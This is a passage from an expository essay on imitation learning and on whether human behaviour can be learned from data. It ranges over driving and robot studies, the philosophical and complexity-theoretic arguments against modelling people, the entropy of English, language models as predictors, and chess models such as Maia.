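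One way to find the true cause of a demonstrator's action is to change the suspect input and watch what the demonstrator does. If somebody switches the dashboard light on by hand, the driver does not brake. De Haan and his co-authors trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either asked the expert about situations in which the subsets disagreed most, or let versions of the network using different subsets act and compared their rewards. The first method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, but the approach assumes that the learner can first separate an image into factors such as the light and the pedestrian. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a hazard. Researchers have mostly found a separate fix for each form of causal confusion. DAgger is the general remedy, but it requires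 many questions to the expert.

### Recent evidence from driving

Driving models still have trouble with the situations they create. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) ran the SimLingo model in a simulator and found that it came within a tenth of a second of a collision much more often than the cars in its training data. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. Further DAgger-style training reduced the share of these near-collisions by 45%.

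More training on recorded driving may not help. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the driving program openpilot. Among comparable versions, the one trained longer on human records predicted the human's path most accurately. It also added the most at-fault failures, though the change in the overall score was too small to distinguish from chance. The final version, adapted for driving in which its own actions determine what comes next, did much better than one trained only on records. In the turning scenes of a 433-scene test, it left its route in 3 scenes instead of 21 and left the road in 6 instead of 14.

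Corrections from people help, but copying them directly captures only part of the benefit. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used records of moments when a human driver had taken over from a driving program. The original program succeeded 70.87% of the time in five kinds of difficult scenario. In one scenario, it braked too gently for a pedestrian and hit him. Imitating the takeovers raised the success rate to 75.30%, which removed about 15% of the failures. The paper's full method raised it to 81.60%, which removed about 37%.

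### Robots that practise

Some robots now combine demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own attempts. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trained it on further demonstrations of each task. As the robot practised, people marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before success. The researchers used these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, trained the policy on all the labelled data, and then prompted it to produce actions labelled as better.

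Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. For assembling boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice their starting level after the second. These figures do not separate the effect of corrections from that of reinforcement learning. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections still raised successes per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, which required folding a shirt with its collar facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections brought the success rate to 97%.

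Amin and colleagues found expert corrections most useful for large mistakes. When an expert takes over, the robot's work is disrupted. Experts also correct inconsistently and cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. Reinforcement learning can improve speed, but according to *OPTED* (2026), it typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and for a driving model each step of practice also requires simulated camera images. A robot that learns from success is also no longer simply a model of the people who trained it, and may do better than they did.

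Most of these robots practised the same tasks they were tested on. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) gave a later model from the same company instructions of three to six steps in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The model followed the instructions much better than the company's earlier models did. Its training data included failed attempts and the practice runs of specialised robots, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. It did worse on familiar tasks when the researchers left out either the labels or the practice runs.

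Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data. In that data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and a model trained on such data often does the same even when told to do something else. The new model was much better than its predecessors at putting the dishes in the bin when asked. However, six rooms are a small sample of the world's homes. And because so much of the training data came from robots, the results do not show how well the model would have done by imitating people alone.

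## Whether people are too complex to be learned from data

Guarantees about imitation usually depend on realizability, the assumption that the person's true policy is among the learner's candidates. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no machine could represent such a policy, or that none could find it in a reasonable time. Their arguments may rule out an exact copy of a person but not a useful approximation. An exact copy of an oil analyst would give the right probability for each of her possible forecasts in every situation, including wars that have not happened yet, while an approximation only has to be close in the situations that actually occur.

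### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early argument that computer programs would not match skilled people, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work. He assumed that a computer can only apply explicit rules to separate facts. Beginners at chess or driving may follow such rules, he argued, but experts respond to the situation as a whole. He also thought nobody could write down rules that capture this skill, because each rule would need another to determine when it applies, and so on without end.

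Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered a similar argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. The argument is that people cannot be machines, because machines follow a complete set of rules and no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour describe what a person will do, such as squeak when pinched. People may lack complete rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour. Turing added that we could never be able to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

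Dreyfus accepted that brains obey the laws of physics, but he doubted that this would help a programmer, because those laws don't describe chess positions or traffic. This was a fair objection to programs written by hand from what experts could put into words, but it is much weaker against a system that learns from examples, because the expert doesn't have to state anything. Goldberg, for example, fitted his models to the psychologists' ratings without asking how they had reached them. Dreyfus later granted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise to unfamiliar situations as people do unless they were built much like people. Approximations are least reliable in those situations.

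Behaviour may also follow a law that is impossible to learn from observation. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another. He defied anyone to predict from its answers what it would do with a number they had not tried. Even a short rule can therefore be very hard to work out from its results.

### The brain as a complex system

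Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument from their earlier book that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. It has three premises:

- A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
- A human being is a complex system, which evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states.
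- Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.

It follows that no computer can reproduce everything a human being does. Most of the dispute is about the last premise, which they support with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing typically loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

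Machine learning relies on a similar agreement between averages. A developer measures the average loss on recorded examples and hopes that the average loss in use will be about the same. This is only guaranteed if the examples in use come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training.

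That conclusion doesn't follow from a lack of ergodicity alone. Suppose someone has two bent coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, and picks one at random to toss forever. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but each history averages either 30% or 70% in the long run, so the process is not ergodic. Anyone could still learn to predict it well after a few hundred tosses. Peters's gamble is just as easy to learn, because a short record of wins and losses reveals both multipliers. Landgrebe and Smith say that such simple examples do not carry over to real complex systems. That may be true, but something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why.

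Landgrebe and Smith's argument also treats a change in the situations people face (covariate shift) like a change in how people respond to them (concept shift). To rule out a model of the analyst, they would have to show that her rule keeps changing in ways that could not be learned from any record. They do say that people can respond suitably to new events without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But how far people's responses to new events follow from their responses to old ones is an empirical question, which the definition of ergodicity cannot settle.

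Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they argue that the brain cannot be copied exactly. A common objection is that the brain is a physical system, and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They answer that the simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that, and even a perfect simulation would give only one possible course of events. They also point out that although neural networks can provably approximate any continuous function, training is not guaranteed to find the right one.

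But an imitator doesn't start from particles, and it can reproduce what someone says without reproducing how her brain produces it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with sorting. Many procedures put a list in order, and the sorted list does not reveal which one somebody used. This is a problem for a psychologist who wants to know the procedure, but someone who only needs the sorted list can use any procedure that works. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) suggests that complexity may also stop neuroscientists from working out how brain activity maps to behaviour.

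Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models among them. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares such partial emulations of the mind to weather forecasts. People plan harvests and flights around forecasts, so the comparison allows for useful approximations of people.

### A theorem that learning people is intractable

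The argument of van Rooij and colleagues is more ambitious, because it is about outputs and is meant to rule out even poor approximations. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of zeros and ones, and a situation has at most n digits. For each situation, a set B_s contains the behaviours that people might show, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia also has a limit K on the length of her program. With at least some non-negligible probability, she must find a program A, no longer than K, such that

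Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance that a random guess would look human. The program only has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, present or future, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps is impractical even for fairly short situations. Van Rooij and colleagues show that Dr. Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists have long failed to solve quickly. Nearly all of them believe that no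 such methods exist, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random pairs, each consisting of a string and a label of 0 or 1, and must decide whether some program of at most a given length predicts every label correctly or no program within that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

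Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours. She could run it many times, test each program it returned on new pairs, and keep the best one. If that program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program could have beaten guessing. If it did not, there is almost certainly no perfect program. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method cannot exist.

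Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however human it looks. But exponentially many errors can still be a small share of all situations. For example, 100 binary digits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, and a program that got 99% of them right would get about 10²⁸ wrong.

### What the theorem leaves out

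The proof has a gap where Dr. Ingenia gives the artificial strings to her learning method. Guerzhoy (2024) noted in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method for learning human behaviour need not work on strings unrelated to human behaviour. If the method fails on them, it can't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution from which a computer could quickly draw examples. With that requirement, the proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

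Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with another task. The mathematics stays the same if D contains labelled photographs from ImageNet, a well-known collection on which machines learned to classify images years ago. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because its general class is hard, when the puzzle may belong to an easy subclass.

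Real behaviour has a lot of structure. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and an analyst's forecast is usually close to her last one. A learner can have a built-in preference for such patterns, called an inductive bias, which makes them easier to learn and other patterns harder. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to look for the same features everywhere in an image. Nobody has proved that a suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that people can be learned from data.

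One could try to repair the theorem by finding something people do that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input beyond recognition. But few people have enough working memory to run one of those in their heads, so they would use pen and paper or a computer. Guerzhoy points out that learning may become much easier if the records include the intermediate steps. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key and the records omit the key, no learner will predict the result. This failure is uninteresting because the records are missing information, as they were for the imitator that could not copy a doctor without a record of what she smelled.

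Predicting how a protein folds is also NP-hard in general. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the proteins found in living things are a small and very regular subset of the possible cases, and the program AlphaFold learned to predict those. Human behaviour may be a similarly regular subset of the cases Dr. Ingenia's problem allows, though this needs to be checked.

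### How far success counts

A successful imitator can refute the claim that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions to learn, though not the theorem itself, which allows for easy ones. The theorem's standard is so low that crude models have met it in narrow settings. The network that predicted fund managers' trades, for example, did much better than a constant guess. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that these are small problems, and that the resources needed will grow explosively as situations become more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify the size at which this should happen, and people face situations of limited size. Language models are a much broader test, because they predict what people write after long and varied passages.

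Sceptics also dispute the scores. Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill that OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. Models from several companies could reproduce some of its reference solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of those flaws made the test reject correct answers, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis. They expect better tests to show that models cannot handle sequences of words absent from their training data. But most long passages that people type are new as whole sequences, so Landgrebe and Smith need to define "absent" more strictly before anyone can test their prediction.

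Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human language, the appearance of people on Earth would have been an almost impossible accident, unless the problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are really easy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human-level language is intractable in itself, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution did not work by fitting a program to records of human behaviour. Children do learn to talk from hearing other people, but they start with a human brain.

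A learner may still make sensible predictions when a pattern is too complex to find. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) considers a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. He proves that if an efficiently computable model predicts these strings at least as well as a fair coin would, it must be almost identical to a fair coin. If the key has 128 bits and the string has 1,000, an observer with unlimited computing power would find only 128 bits of real uncertainty, but the best feasible model has to treat all 1,000 bits as random.

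A model can treat the analyst the same way. If she raises her forecast 60% of the time for reasons too intricate to learn, the model can correctly predict a 60% chance. It would be a useful approximation but a poor copy, because it couldn't predict which times she will raise the forecast. Researchers who used a flexible algorithm to estimate the irreducible error would mistake her reasons for noise. Fortnow does not claim that learners always find the best feasible model. For example, if the data are messages paired with their encrypted versions, a program containing the key would predict perfectly, but learning that program would mean breaking the cipher.

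### Ten bits per second

What people say and do contains little information compared with what goes on inside them, which is also a reason to think they can be learned from data. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

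Their main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can usually guess much of what comes next. That makes 10 bits per second. Other activities give similar figures:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
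| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figures differ by as much as a factor of ten, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also depend on what counts as behaviour. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key and when she yawns or blinks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A model that had to reproduce every twitch of her fingers would have far more to predict, but hardly anyone needs such a model.

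The figure of 10 bits per second for typing already assumes a good predictor of English. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would produce nearly 48 bits per second. The rate is lower because English is predictable to someone who knows it. The figure therefore partly measures how regular people's writing is, and does not independently explain that regularity. Typists rely on it too, and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

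Several limits on people make it plausible that their behaviour is simpler than the cases used in hardness proofs. People can hold little in mind at once, they follow one conversation at a party or one line of play in chess at a time, and they cannot take many steps in a few seconds of deliberate thought. They also share most of their biology, and those who grow up together share a language and customs, so a learner can use what it learns from one person to predict another. However, the limits on memory, attention and thinking speed apply mainly to deliberate thought. The brain processes sights and sounds in parallel on a vast scale, so recognising a face can be quick and still depend on a very complicated rule.

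### What a low rate does not imply

A low output rate limits how much there is to predict each second, but not how complex the rule producing the output can be. Someone who answers yes or no to questions n binary digits long gives one bit per answer, but could be following any of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ rules. For ten-digit questions, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 decimal digits. Turing's program replied within two seconds with a sixteen-digit number. That is about 53 bits, or roughly 27 bits per second, which is no faster than a person reads, yet Turing thought its answers were impossible to predict.

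Zheng and Meister also give an upper limit on how much information a person contains, which is more relevant to the complexity of the rule. The genome contains at most about 6 billion bits. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would add about 30 billion. The total of about 36 billion bits would fit on a small memory stick, although the brain's connections could in principle store about ten thousand times as much. Christiano had guessed that a model of a person might need more than 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 3,000 times Zheng and Meister's total.

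The limit is less secure than the arithmetic makes it look. It assumes that experience shapes the brain only through what people consciously take in, which Zheng and Meister argue but do not prove. It also leaves out chance events during the brain's growth, which neither genes nor experience determine. Predicting what the analyst will say next from a genome and a life's experience would require simulating how a brain grows and learns, so even a short description might be impossibly slow to run or to find.

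Slow output also makes an individual harder to learn, because it yields little data. If the analyst typed for eight hours every day, she would produce about 100 million bits a year, and would need more than 300 years to reach Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the information a person contains. Records of her behaviour therefore can't be expected to single out an exact copy of her, even if the right program is among the candidates. A useful approximation needs much less data from her, because a model can learn English, arithmetic and the habits of oil analysts from other people.

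## What imitation at scale shows in text and chess

Language models learn from text by a huge number of people, most of whom wrote far too little for anyone to model them separately. The training is close to behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word that averages four or five characters. The loss is the same negative logarithm as for the fund managers' trades, and its expected value is the cross-entropy, which has two parts:

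Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q).

Here p is the true probability of each possible next token and q is the model's. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second term is zero if the model's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. Suppose writers follow "the price of a" with "barrel" 70% of the time and "tonne" 30%. The entropy is then 0.88 bits, which is also the cross-entropy of a perfect model. A model that gives each word 50% has a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

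### How predictable English is

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person read part of a passage and kept guessing the next letter or space until she got it right. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters.

Shannon pointed out that the numbers of guesses contain all the information in the passage. A mathematically identical twin of the guesser, in effect an exact model of that person, could recover the text from those numbers alone, because the twin would make the same guesses in the same order.

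If q_i is the share of characters that the best possible guesser finds on the i-th guess, the entropy per character lies between two bounds:

Σ i (q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ Σ q_i log₂(1/q_i).

The bounds differ because different probabilities can produce the same guesses. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. The entropy is 0.72 bits per character if every letter is an 80–20 choice, but only 0.40 if 60% of the letters are certain and the rest are even choices between two candidates.

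When the guesser knew about 100 preceding letters, her first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. These figures are rough because they come from 100 samples of a single book. In later experiments, people bet on the next letter instead of only guessing it, which gave about 1.3 bits. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) stresses that Shannon's game requires only the best guess, whereas a language model has to estimate probabilities.

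In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the exercise with four language models in place of the guesser. With 100 characters of context from web pages, the models' results fell within Shannon's bounds. As the context grew to about 10,000 characters, their uncertainty kept falling slowly, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and the models' uncertainty about it did seem to level off. Longer context may help partly because it reveals more about the text's subject and author, but Scheibner and colleagues also see evidence that characters depend directly on others thousands of characters earlier.

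Developers have estimated a floor in another way, by extrapolating from models of different sizes. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the losses of more than 400 language models with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms vanish as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data. The fit gave an E of 1.69, or about 2.4 bits per token. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI recovered much of the data from a figure in the original paper, fitted the formula again and got 1.82, or about 2.6 bits. Neither figure is a constant of the English language. Both depend on the mixture of texts and on how much context the models could use, as the irreducible error of a lottery experiment depends on what the researchers measured.

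### Where predicting a person becomes predicting the world

Imagine a printed table of temperatures that a weather observer read off a thermometer every morning. The observer's policy is simple: look at the thermometer, round to the nearest degree and write down the number. Anyone who could see the thermometer could predict the entry almost perfectly. A language model has only the earlier rows, so it has to predict

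P(entry | text) = Σ P(entry | reading) × P(reading | text),

where the sum runs over the possible readings. The first factor describes the observer and the second describes the weather. Knowing the observer helps with the layout of the table, the rounding and perhaps a fondness for even numbers. But if ten readings are equally likely given the earlier rows, an entry costs 3.3 bits, and only better meteorology can reduce that. Text often leaves out what the writer saw, and the model then has to predict the world as well as the writer.

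Some AI safety researchers argue that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 can write "8,633 = 89 × 97". To predict what follows the equals sign, a model has to factorise 8,633, and for large numbers factorising is far harder than multiplying. A chemist can also report the result of an experiment without being able to predict it beforehand. Predicting which mistake somebody will make may likewise take more knowledge than making it.

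The argument shows that the writers' abilities set no upper limit on what the training rewards, but it shows much less about what a model learns. For example, the loss would also reward a model for predicting next week's lottery numbers, which no amount of training will achieve. A network of limited size learns the methods that lower its loss using the least capacity, and reproducing the reasoning that leads to someone's systematic mistakes may take less capacity than any other way of predicting them.

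*Simulators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, focuses on what happens when a user runs the model by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. The resulting text may contain simulacra, the post's term for speakers with beliefs and goals. These are distinct from the model, which will produce either side of an argument, or both. According to the post, a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to the limit of its own power.

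One can write this as another sum, over the kinds of writer w who might have produced the text:

P(next | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next | text, w).

If a text opens with a few misspelt lines, its writer is more likely to be careless, so a language model predicts more misspellings, even if it would have spelt the same words correctly after a polished opening. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have given a better one.

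These two views are compatible, because the first is about how hard prediction can be and the second is about what a predictor produces when its output becomes its input. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell how much of a model's success comes from modelling people and how much from modelling the world.

### Chess, where the world is known

In chess, the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and websites record every move. Once the position is known, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the player.

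*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) trained nine networks, all called Maia, on games from the chess website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. The networks then predicted the moves people had played, excluding the first five moves by each side and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. For comparison, two superhuman programs, Stockfish and Leela, predicted the same moves. The table gives the accuracy of each at the rating where it did best.

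| Predictor | Best accuracy | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |

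Since a typical position allows 20 or more moves, even Stockfish did far better than chance. Good players and good programs often choose the same move. But weakening a program did not make it play more like a human. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, better than its weaker versions did. One version of Leela matched 40% of players' moves whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A program can therefore lose as often as a beginner while making different mistakes. Maia predicted even large blunders better than Leela did.

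Strong chess programs look ahead by searching through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia therefore imitated people better without looking ahead, at least when they were amateurs playing fairly fast games.

### Successors to Maia

The original networks lost much of their accuracy when they predicted players outside their own band, as *Maia-2* (2024) reports. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), treats a game as a language model treats text, predicting each move from all the earlier ones. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.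 These are the scores on 884,049 positions from Lichess games played in 2022:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 did better than Maia-2 although nobody designed it to play chess. It had an advantage, because its input included the earlier moves of each game and Maia-2's did not.

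Six years of work raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, and Monroe and colleagues think this is partly because weak and intermediate players apply simple ideas inconsistently. Even a small network can learn those ideas, but the inconsistency adds error that no model can remove, and accuracy for these players seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a larger network improves accuracy several times more for them than for weaker players.

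Some of the apparent randomness in weak players' moves can disappear when the model has more information. Showing a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions along with the current one raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains for low-rated players. Under the rules of chess, most of this history is irrelevant to the best move, so it probably helps by revealing something about the player, such as a plan she has begun. Going back 31 positions gave no further improvement.

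Maia-3 also shows how one network can imitate many players. It represents a rating k by mixing two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

For a player rated 1200, the mixture is 76% weak and 24% strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes changing the mixture as moving along a straight line while everything else in the network stays fixed. Maia-2 instead uses 11 rating categories, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes that it is trained to match people at each level, including their mistakes. The same network can thus predict a beginner's blunder and an expert's better move in the same position. This resembles the picture in *Simulators*, except that the user states the player's level, so the network does not have to infer it.

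### What one player's games add

A rating measures how well someone plays, but two players with the same rating may like different openings or make different mistakes. *Matilda* reviews earlier attempts to model named players. Training Maia further on one person's games raised its accuracy for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the extra training did not work, and the ordinary Maia was often better. At 30 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 150,000 decisions. The entrants to CPC18, who failed to beat the average when predicting individuals, had only 625 choices from each individual.

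A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games from a new player. It uses them to find a suitable starting point among prototype players it already models well, so most of what it uses to predict her was learned from other people. Recognising a player is easier than predicting her moves. Other researchers have reliably identified people from just a few of their games, because many small habits can together distinguish a player even if each one rarely decides a move.

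### How an imitator can outplay its teachers

A model trained only on the games of weak players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

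Before drawing a move, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. A perfect imitator then plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and virtually always close to 0. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, much as a vote among the players would.

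Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if all the teachers contribute equally in every situation, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it can beat its teacher even when it has only one, if that teacher makes mistakes at random. Similarly, models of clinical psychologists made better diagnoses than the psychologists did. For the chess model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning.

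Voting makes shared mistakes more frequent. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the imitator makes it 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near 0. This may be why the third model failed. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than the weaker groups did. Random lapses may roughly explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't seem to explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

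Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. Real people often share misconceptions, but an imitator can still benefit if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each gets half of a mixed test right. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an imitator will be right 74% of the time even at a temperature of 1. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the imitator can outdo both in this way only if

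E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert does on a question and g is the share of the text on it that each one writes. Confident amateurs who write a great deal can make this negative. A model may also combine facts that different people know and so answer a question that none of them could.

### Training that goes beyond imitation

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further with reinforcement learning. They reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. This makes these answers more probable, whether or not any person would have written them. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which preserves some of the imitation.

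In chess, the two kinds of training can produce very different players. Leela learned by playing against itself, and about 12 million games are enough to take it from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Maia uses an adapted version of the same type of network, and training on 12 million human games made it good at predicting amateurs' moves. Today's chatbots have usually had both kinds of training, so their skill at mathematics or programming is weak evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. The probability they assign to a word may also no longer be a good estimate of how often people would write it.

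## How well language models predict people in experiments and surveys

A chatbot's later training can pull its probabilities away from what people would say, but researchers can also train a language model directly on records of human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they transcribed into English, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each record covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and which keys they pressed. In one experiment, participants learn by trial and error which trees grow best in each of two gardens.

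Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Its training was close to pure behaviour cloning, because the loss counted only the tokens that recorded people's responses, not those that recorded the instructions or the points people won. Binz and colleagues left Llama's existing parameters unchanged and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

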